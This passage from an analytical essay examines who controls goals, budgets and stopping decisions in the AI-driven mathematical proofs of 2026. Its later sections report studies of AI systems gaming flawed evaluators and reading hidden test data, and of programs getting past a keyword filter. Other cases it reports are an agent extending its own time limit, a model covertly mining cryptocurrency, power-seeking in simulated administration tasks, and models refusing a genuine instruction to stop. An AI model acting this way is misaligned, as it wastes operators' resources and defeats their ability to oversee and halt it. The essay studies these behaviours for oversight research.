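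About 87 percent of the improvement over the baseline comes from one problem, the Heilbronn triangle, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The same problem stands out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which examines how many tokens a search uses. A candidate in an evolutionary search uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens because the prompt contains earlier programs, while a fresh attempt written from the problem description alone uses only about 4,000 to 6,000. With 2.7 million tokens, an operator can therefore generate about 100 candidates with EvoX or, at 5,000 tokens each, 540 fresh attempts.

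With equal tokens, search beat fresh attempts by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, the margins were 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues explain that improving a good program keeps producing better results on that problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good. They could compare only the early part of each search, while its results were still improving, so the true margins are probably larger.

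The three methods included EvoX, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much a model's own strategies help. EvoX did slightly better than OpenEvolve, relative to fresh attempts, on four of the five tasks and equally well on the fifth, with an average lead of about 2 percentage points. Its lead over AdaEvolve, which adapts its search by rules that people wrote, was about 1 point. The gain from model control is small, and the methods differ in other ways too.

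Qu and colleagues report that CORAL typically needed 5 to 20 tests to reach its final score, while fixed searches needed 60 to 100. But an agent may read, experiment and reason for a long time before each test, so counting tests understates the resources it uses. AgentDiscover's comparisons are better evidence because they hold spending equal.

Some hand-made strategies help. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a search can lose by ignoring what its steps cost. Suppose there are ten lines of search, and a step on any of them improves the score by the same amount. A step costs $1 on one line and $10 on each of the others. With $100, the best plan makes 100 improvements on the cheap line. The paper proves that a controller that ignores cost, and so can't tell which line is cheap, can expect in the worst case at most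 1/10 + 1/10, or 20 percent, of the best plan's improvement.

Their own controller, CostAda, credits each step for progress relative to its cost and explores less as the money runs out. People wrote all of these rules. In 13 of 16 combinations of task and model, CostAda matched the final score of its strongest rival with half the budget or less. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not test CostAda, so their results don't show whether an agent would beat a good hand-written controller that takes cost into account.

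Two smaller studies suggest that much of an agent's success comes from something other than lengthy reasoning. In one of them, *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) made an agent follow the steps of the scientific method while it designed a program to find recurring patterns in DNA. Smith then tested ten versions of the agent's loop, most with parts of the method removed. Seven failed to beat a procedure that repeatedly asked the same model for a fresh solution and kept the best one. The full method did worse than this procedure and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. This is evidence against making an agent reason at length, but Smith imposed the method, so the study does not test an agent that chooses its own.

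*Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) reports that the strength of the model accounted for most of the difference in results. Within tens of candidates, Claude Opus 5 reached results that a small model running on a laptop did not reach within hundreds. Aids such as a notebook and a ban on repeated constructions seemed to help the small model, but changed Claude's results by at most 0.001 in single runs. This supports the idea that strong models outgrow human help. But a strong model may also gain less from directing the search itself, if most of its attempts are good anyway.

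So most of this work shows that elaborate hand-made strategies add little, which is a weaker claim than that models are good planners. AgentDiscover gives direct evidence for the stronger claim, but its agent could also test code before submitting it, which the models inside OpenEvolve and EvoX could not. Organon comes closer to separating planning from testing, because the agents that wrote its candidates could not run code. It still beat its rivals on all ten algorithm-design tasks, with an average score 20.5 percent above EvoX's. However, it trailed EvoX on two of three mathematical tasks, and the systems were compared at equal numbers of candidates, not tokens. To measure the value of control itself, researchers would have to run one agent twice with the same tools and budget, and let a fixed rule choose its starting points in one run.

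### Scarce attention and predictable bills

A laboratory may hand a decision to the model without such proof because the person who would make it is busy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says laboratories also build agents partly because customers ask for them.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Suppose such a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At a 23 percent success rate, delegating takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time on average and saves almost nothing. At 46 percent, it takes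 2.1 hours and saves 29 percent. Agents can therefore quickly become worth adopting while they still fail more than half the time.

Success rates ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to 79 percent for monitoring training runs. Whoever decides whether to stop a run spends much of their time watching it, so a busy team might hand over that decision early. But people still chose the tasks in these figures, and they may have handed over the ones that looked most suitable. If so, the rates would be lower for research in general.

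In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The new goal might change who makes search decisions, because a researcher usually does more than the assigned work an intern does. Researchers also pick problems, abandon weak projects and ask for more computing time.

People can formally keep a decision but lose control of it in practice. Deciding once a day whether to renew each of 40 runs, at ten minutes per decision, would take an operator 6 hours and 40 minutes. With 80 runs, the operator would have to write a rule, delegate the decisions or approve requests without reading them. Gwern sees signs of such unread approvals in the American drone programme, where operational pressure seemed to be turning human overseers into rubber stamps.

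Competition threatens human control of the total budget less than it threatens other parts of the outer loop, because whoever pays for the AI will want to know the cost in advance. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A customer who buys models from another company has a further reason to control the total, since the seller earns more when the model decides to use more. A fixed budget may also do little to make an agent less effective, because the agent can divide it as skilfully as an open-ended one.

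The exception is when rivals are racing for the same result, as they were with the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. A day spent waiting for approval may then matter more than the money spent on computing. But a laboratory can avoid that delay by approving a large budget at the start, so it does not need to let the model set the budget.

Liability does less to slow automation in mathematics than in other fields. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, yet high-speed trading stayed automated. A failed proof harms nobody, so a company has little legal reason to keep a person choosing the next lemma. It has a stronger reason to supervise an agent that can access other people's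 computers.

Even when people firmly control the total budget for a run, that limit may protect less than it seems to, because the run can be part of a larger project. Suppose a laboratory gives a managing agent $10,000 to divide among 20 problems, each with its own agent. People have fixed the $10,000, but the managing agent can spend $500 on each problem or $5,000 on one. This makes commercial sense because some problems are worth far more effort than others and nobody knows which at the start. But each of the other agents now depends on the managing agent for more compute, and could get it by writing encouraging reports, just as it could with a human operator, except that no person needs to read them.

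## Who made the decisions behind the large AI proofs of 2026

The large proofs of 2026 are a good place to look for signs that competition is moving decisions into the model. OpenAI and Anthropic badly wanted the results, and they had models that could work for days and the money to run them. The main evidence is the companies' own accounts of how several of the results came about, though each company gains when its model looks independent.

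### Thousands of problems, one prompt each

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI described the human supervision as limited, but staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. So people made some of the decisions about allocation and restarts.

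By the start of August, OpenAI had more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. One settles a central question in group theory, and another proves an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An early version of the model Astra found the arguments. People then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote the proofs in Lean.

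OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 per result, but the wording could also mean $2,000 for all ten. The figure excludes failures, and Willison notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many there were or which prompts it used. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, confirmed that it had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Brown as adding that the company could have spent far more.

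People therefore chose the problems and kept the spending on each one low. Mathematical advice seems to have mattered little. Within a day, Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had solved five of the ten with Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. He called the setup "totally autonomous". He gave the model no hints, but knowing that these problems were within a model's reach and worth a day's computing helped him choose the goal. OpenAI had not known this when it started.

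OpenAI used the same approach on a much larger scale in October, when it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The prompt included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open", Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*.

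If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole evaluation used about 12,000 hours, or 32 per family of results. The model decided how to use its three hours on each attempt, and people or their code decided everything else. This was the most productive release of the year, so a laboratory can get a lot of mathematics from a model without letting it choose problems or divide a budget among them. The exceptions to the fixed procedure included two of the hardest results, one on the zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, and OpenAI has said less about who made the decisions for those.

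### A second attempt at the zeta function

Anthropic's first big result of August began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who was not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to the model. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do.

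According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude came up with 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, agents that it launched and briefed. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

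After 650 failures, an operator has good reason not to pay for another idea of the same kind. The second session was closer to a new method, because the subagents worked in much more depth, running 2,400 commands and checking their work against known zeros. That session happened only because Sumner asked for it, though he did not design the method.

Inside that session, Claude allocated the subagents. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) gives the transcript of one subagent, which worked for three and a half hours on the night of August 3. The coordinating Claude, not a person, instructed it to develop a particular idea. That idea did not work, and the subagent then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions had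 not suggested.

Sumner asked for a proof of the hypothesis, but Claude proved a different theorem and offered to write it up. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

On August 7, Anthropic launched a longer run to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The goal was more predictable because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents finished the task in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the zeta bound took.

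People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. The agents made nearly all the decisions about what to prove next, using a graph that showed which statements depended on which. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally suggested priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

The most important human decision came before the successful run, when people recognized that the old setup was failing and restarted the work with a new one. In several earlier attempts, the agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic credits the success to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maintains the graph and lets agents search for finished theorems.

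At least twice, the agents also greatly overestimated how long the remaining work would take, which matters to anyone who sets a budget from their reports. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan gave one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had rated at "weeks" took another two hours and sixteen minutes. An operator who relied on these estimates might have granted far too much compute, or given up on a run that was nearly done. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives no sign that the agents exaggerated to get more time, and they may simply have underestimated their own speed.

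When the platform marked the theorem as proved at the end of the run, a team member excitedly asked whether the whole thing was now formalized. An agent replied that the platform checked statements one at a time and that an independent check of the whole proof was still to come. This is slight evidence against the worry that models inflate their reports. However, Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and nobody relied on this answer to decide whether to extend the run.

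### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

People directed much more of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 staff set groups of agents, running an internal model still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups were asked to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. OpenAI therefore paid for work on both possible answers, and no agent had to choose between them.

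One of the problems thought to be easier concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a flow that breaks down without any outside force. The staff, who had not expected this result, decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The group that eventually succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

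People also moved the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available during the effort. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. In Cade Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumble bee carrying pollen between the groups. Even here, a model shared in the decision, because Codex helped choose which findings to pass on.

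The agents found a breakdown on September 5, 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof. If the Euler agents started at the first launch, people had only about 38 hours to move the agents and share findings before the solution arrived. They did so in time, so human decisions can be fast enough for a run of this kind.

The Navier–Stokes problem took about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In a September post, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million and the 31 million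 tokens used for the zeta bound would cost $1,550.

People could not have directed the work within the groups in detail. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes over the 88 hours, an average of more than eight per second, which is faster than anyone can read. The staff divided effort among problems and groups, and the agents chose how to split it among lemmas and lines of attack.

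Large runs also spend money so quickly that a person with the power to stop one may act too late. The Fermat run used about 23 million tokens an hour, which would cost about $1,100 at Astra's price. The Navier–Stokes effort averaged about 1.5 billion an hour, or $74,000. If a run of that size stalls just as its operator goes to sleep for eight hours, it will waste nearly $600,000 unless a preset limit stops it first.

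### What the rumour changed

OpenAI started this work because of a rumour. On August 31, Alpöge posted two words online, "Augustus Mirabilis", a play on the Latin for a miraculous year. OpenAI staff took them to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says only that it heard rumours of two solutions on September 1, and Peter Woit points out in his blog post *A Modest Proposal* that the company did not name their source. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they had been curious whether their own models could do it too.

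The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent most of a year on related problems, with help from both companies' models. By August 22 they had a checked proof that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but they had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The rumour nevertheless had a large effect on spending. In August, Brown said that OpenAI had spent little on each problem and could spend much more. A month later, it spent millions of dollars in less than a week. OpenAI also attributes the effort to a sudden improvement in its internal model, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The improvement might have led to a large test anyway, but the rumour explains why the company began that day and started with the Millennium problems.

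People decided the goal, the total budget and its division among problems, and the race did not lead them to hand these decisions to the agents. If anything, they intervened more often here than in the October evaluation, where nobody was racing to finish a particular problem. This makes sense, because a researcher's attention is worth spending on a famous problem with a bill of millions of dollars, but not on one of 4,000 three-hour attempts. The simplest version of the competition argument therefore does not fit this case. However, one four-day race is limited evidence about longer races, in which tired staff might hand over more decisions.

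The race shows that a budget controlled by people can be very large. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to trigger millions of dollars in spending. How much an operator values a proof depends on what rivals seem to be doing, so a person may multiply a budget a thousandfold overnight for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

The race also left people less time to understand the results. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned a more elegant account of their work but published early after word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that one of their three papers was "AI slop". Understanding AI argues that if every company behaved like OpenAI, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready. That secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn who had directed a run.

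Buckmaster also asked whether his sessions with OpenAI's products had helped its model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks an indirect contribution from de-identified usage data is unlikely but cannot rule it out. If that data did contribute, some human guidance reached the agents through training, and even a complete list of prompts would not show it.

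### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous proof of the year is also the least documented. Alpöge released it with a four-page note that includes a timeline compiled by Claude. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026) reports that the timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, or 41 days. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, citing the BBC, gives a similar figure, six weeks. The first entry is a result called the "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz says OpenAI had announced that day. So the project apparently began from a rival's publication.

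In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting called function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof uses calculus to detect how many times over a function vanishes at a point. This method has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate them. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he writes that he guided the work to a setting where the same tricks might apply.

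Claude then took the lead. A long chain of "theta lifts", which are transformations between functions with many symmetries, replaced repeated vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a million when *X* is a trillion. Press accounts disagree about who thought of using a chain. In the note, Alpöge writes that earlier ideas "led us" to consider chaining, and credits Claude with the length. He describes tens of such moments and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

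Control of the search thus seems to have passed from a person to the model partway through, and no account mentions a decision to hand it over. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, yet he could no longer follow the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He could presumably still have ended the work at any time, but a person who cannot follow an argument has little basis for choosing how to continue it.

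Much about the outer loop remains unknown. According to the Wall Street Journal, Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his compute budget. The published accounts also do not make clear whether the 41 days were one long run or hundreds of short ones, how often a line of work failed, or who decided to try again. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the proof, so company leaders had a say in its publication. It is unclear whether they had approved the computing beforehand.

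An advisory group on mathematics and AI had already urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI's October release met part of this request by giving estimates of compute and the number of problems attempted, but the Riemann note falls well short of it.

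At the Fermat run's rate of tokens per line, writing the 17 million lines of Lean would have taken about eight billion tokens, costing about $400,000 at Astra's public price. That is a small fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. This estimate is very rough because it leaves out the search for the argument, which could have cost far more, and because the two projects may have used tokens very differently.

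### The decisions side by side

The table sets out who made the main decisions in each case. "Unknown" means that no published account settles the matter.

| Case | Goal | Total budget | Allocation | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | People chose the problems | People kept spending low; exact limits unknown | People among problems; unknown within each | Unknown |
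| Zeta bound, August | A person set the hypothesis as the goal; Claude delivered a related bound | 31 million tokens used; any cap unknown | Claude | A person asked for the second attempt |
| Fermat in Lean, August | People | Six billion tokens used; any cap unknown | Agents, with occasional priorities from people | People restarted on a new platform |
| Navier–Stokes, September | People | People committed millions of dollars; any cap unknown | People among problems and groups, with help from Codex; agents within groups | People redirected groups during the effort; other restarts unknown |
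| October release | People chose about 4,000 problems | About three hours per result on average; limits unknown | Mostly a fixed procedure among problems; the model within each | Mostly a single prompt; exceptions unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis, October to November | Alpöge | Unknown | Alpöge chose the early direction and Claude led later; the rest unknown | Unknown |

In every case people set the original goal. No account describes a model raising its own budget, but the records are weakest on budgets. Companies usually report how much a run used, but not whether it had a cap, who could have raised the cap, or whether the model knew about it. A run that used six billion tokens would look the same in these accounts whether it had a firm limit of ten billion or no limit.

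In none of these projects is a model documented as working for months without human steering. The Riemann proof took six weeks, and Alpöge steered at least the early part. The Fermat agents worked for 11 days with occasional advice, and the second session on the zeta function lasted a day and a half with little human input beyond encouragement. The October attempts had the least human input and averaged about three hours of computing. Companies may have had longer runs that they have not made public.

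Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much unsupervised work a run contains. If all 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. The true figure is lower because many joined later. Still, a laboratory can now fit a very long search into a week by running agents in parallel, and a rule that requires a person to review each run every month would miss such a search entirely.

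It is harder to say whether Sumner controlled the work on the zeta bound by telling Claude to "keep going". Doing so was certainly a decision, since Claude would not have found the bound if he had accepted the 650 failures, and each later message committed more compute. He controlled whether the work continued but had almost no influence on its direction.

This kind of control improves safety only if the person would sometimes refuse to continue. A few lines of code could replace an operator who always says "keep going." Refusing for a good reason also requires some way to judge progress, and Sumner was not a mathematician. He did not need to judge it very well when the cost was perhaps $1,550. The Navier–Stokes effort cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, so anyone deciding whether to continue it would need to know much more about the state of the work.

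In this case, the pressure for more compute came from the person. Claude at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress, and encouragement seems to have helped it overcome this doubt. A model inclined to seek resources would not have needed persuading. Anthropic suggests that the doubt came from training data that described how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, future models may not share it, because their training data will also cover the events of 2026.

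## Whether models working under limits try to exceed them

In the zeta function research, a person pushed for more work and the model hesitated. Other AI systems have exceeded limits that people set. Some got a score that their work had not earned, while others exceeded a limit on time or spending, or took resources that nobody had granted. A model might also persuade people to grant it more resources, which would break no limit. A budget held by people is meant to guard against all of these except the unearned scores.

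### Scores that the work had not earned

Mathematical searches often produce false scores. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. Some loopholes came from evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the evaluator checks only 1,000 evenly spaced points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass and may score higher than every valid function.

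Farahbakhsh and colleagues found flaws in the evaluators for five of the eleven standard tasks on which they tested AgentDiscover. The inflated score of 0.9259 on signal processing came from a program that returned two numbers instead of a whole signal. Even the corrected evaluator gives the exact right answer only 0.727, less than the 0.7948 that AgentDiscover reached, because the formula rewards smoothness. Another task was to reorder the rows of a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. A program that discarded the table and returned one row repeatedly scored 0.994, while the best legitimate program scored 0.737.

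None of these programs gained a longer run, more money or a bigger machine. A search that has reached 0.994 by repeating a row would gain little from another hundred candidates, and its run may even end early if the operator notices an impossible result and stops it to repair the evaluator.

Behavior on one of the five tasks came closer to an attempt to gain resources. Programs had to spread work evenly across machines, and the evaluator scored them on a future workload they were not supposed to see. Some programs read the hidden data anyway, which raised the score from 0.25 to 0.44. After a different leak, through text the programs printed, the score rose from a legitimate 0.153 to 0.201. The agent gained access that nobody meant to give it, but used it only to score better on the task.

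Farahbakhsh and colleagues had tried to block the hidden file with a list of forbidden words, but the programs got past it. Operators also use this kind of barrier to protect budgets, and Google Cloud's advice to reject candidates that contain risky commands relies on a similar filter. A filter that fails to protect a data file may also fail to protect a cloud account, so it is safer to leave nothing valuable on the machine.

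### Time and spending limits

The best-known early case is from 2024 and involves The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments took too long, it tried to extend its own time limit instead of making them faster. The limit was in code that the system could edit, and more time would have let the experiments finish, so it had both the ability and an incentive to extend the limit. But this is an anecdote about an old model, and it doesn't show how often models try to exceed their limits.

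Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, measured what happens when an agent is merely told its budget. Their system gives a model a faulty program, runs the corrected version that the model returns, and tells it how many hidden tests the new version passed. This repeats up to ten times. The budget was 1,532 tokens, set to cover about two attempts, and the researchers ran 136 tasks four times under each condition:

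| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the model its budget reduced spending by 8 percent, but it still spent six times that budget. This may not have been disobedience. The model saw no running total, and after each failure the surrounding code sent new test results and waited for another attempt. The model could give up only by replying three times without any code, so it may have assumed, as a person might, that it was supposed to keep working.

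Most of the token use beyond the budget came from runs that were stuck. When the budget was stated but not enforced, 121 of the 544 runs reached an emergency ceiling of 40,000 tokens that the model did not know about. The model never repaired the program in 128 runs, so it seems that nearly every failed run continued until the ceiling stopped it. Most runs on an open mathematical problem fail, so the same behavior there would take most runs over budget.

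When code enforced the budget, telling the model about it brought no benefit. The model repaired slightly fewer programs when told its budget than when given an unrelated sentence instead, though the difference may be due to chance. These results come from one open model with 30 billion parameters, and stronger models may respond better to a stated limit. The results are consistent with earlier work, however. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites a study of a method called TALE, in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their prompts.

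Models differ in how much of a cap they use, even when code enforces it. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, allowed 20 steps for work that took people about ten. Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps in 0.5 percent of rounds and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2 percent. Doubling the cap raised Gemini's pass rate from 3 to 13 percent, but 44 percent of its rounds still ended at the cap, with many of the extra steps spent on rereading files and repeating commands. This waste is not evidence that the model would have exceeded the cap if it had found a way.

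Many real overruns happen without a model deciding to spend more. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, some costing thousands of dollars. Typical causes are a program that keeps retrying a failed step and a framework with no spending cap. The cases come from public complaints, so they cannot show how common overruns are.

Eleven of Khan's cases involve a fault that matters for large mathematical runs. If ten agents share a budget with $100 left, and all ten check the balance before any of them has paid for a $30 step, they can spend $300 in total. In Khan's test of this fault, careless accounting code overspent in all 30 trials, while three careful versions never did. With thousands of agents, an operator could greatly exceed a budget even if every agent stayed within the balance it saw.

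### Resources that nobody had granted

The most serious case comes from the training of ROME, an open-source agent model. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs, and they consistently coincided with the model's use of tools and running of code.

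The logs showed that the model itself had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The report gives no rate, so the mining could have happened in a handful of episodes or in hundreds.

People had bought all of these processors and decided how to use them. The model moved part of the computing power from training to mining, which could in principle have brought in money, but it did not increase the total. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning. That explanation is incomplete, because it is hard to see how mining would have helped with the tasks or raised the model's score. The case is better evidence for a learned tendency than for an incentive, and the model may have repeated something from its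 training data.

For an operator, the leak in the sandbox matters more than the cause. The argument for human-held budgets assumes that nothing the model does can affect its resources, but in this case the assumption was false and nobody knew. The developers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

Tests on finished models find much less. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. In one task, the model has to create an account that lets an auditor read certain files. If it also gives itself unlimited control of the machine, that counts as seeking power. A language model judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4 percent of the total. After this correction, the models' rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5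 Pro. Acquiring resources, which included hoarding them and collecting unnecessary data, averaged 0.87 percent before the correction.

Some of the higher figures reflect confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began them without instructions, guessing what they required. The low totals are accurate only if the judge missed nothing, which the researchers checked on just a sample. In a separate test, they prompted a model to expand its privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can at least detect blatant cases.

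Models sought power in 8.7 percent of cases when they needed 16 to 20 steps for a task, compared with 1.0 percent when they needed five or fewer. The pattern held when the researchers compared runs of the same task, so it does not arise only because some tasks are both long and tempting. But it was clear in only some of the models, and Gemini's confusion may account for part of it.

The same experiment also tested whether models would stop when told to, and the results were more worrying. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert that told it to abandon its task and included a code word it had been given at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60 to 70 percent of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 40 percent. Claude argued that an attacker must have stolen the code word. This suspicion was not absurd, because the alert arrived in the same way as any user's message, but the alert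 was genuine. An operator who wants to end a run should therefore stop the process itself rather than rely on asking the model to stop.

### Whether the tests invite the behaviour

A common objection to these experiments is that the prompt strongly suggests the bad behaviour. A model trained on many stories about AIs facing replacement may produce the expected ending when given another one. In one earlier test, models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates, but later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

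In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed their test to avoid this. They gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks with files, tools and written policies. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The rules allow the model to scale back services or ask for an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without the required approval. Code checked what the model had done, so the result did not depend on interpreting its words.

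The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers then varied one condition at a time. Calling the task critical made no difference. When they blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, the number of runs with a shortcut rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210.

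Another comparison tested whether models take a shortcut because it is useful or out of habit. The policy allowed the shortcut in both versions, but in one it no longer helped with the task. Models used it 7.6 percentage points less often in that version, so at least some of the behaviour depends on whether the shortcut is useful, as the theory of incentives predicts. The models don't seem to have planned from the start to take the shortcut, since they tried the official procedure first in 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers could trace clearly.

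In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. This suggests that a simple precaution for mathematical runs is to let the model end a run by reporting failure and to treat that as an acceptable result.

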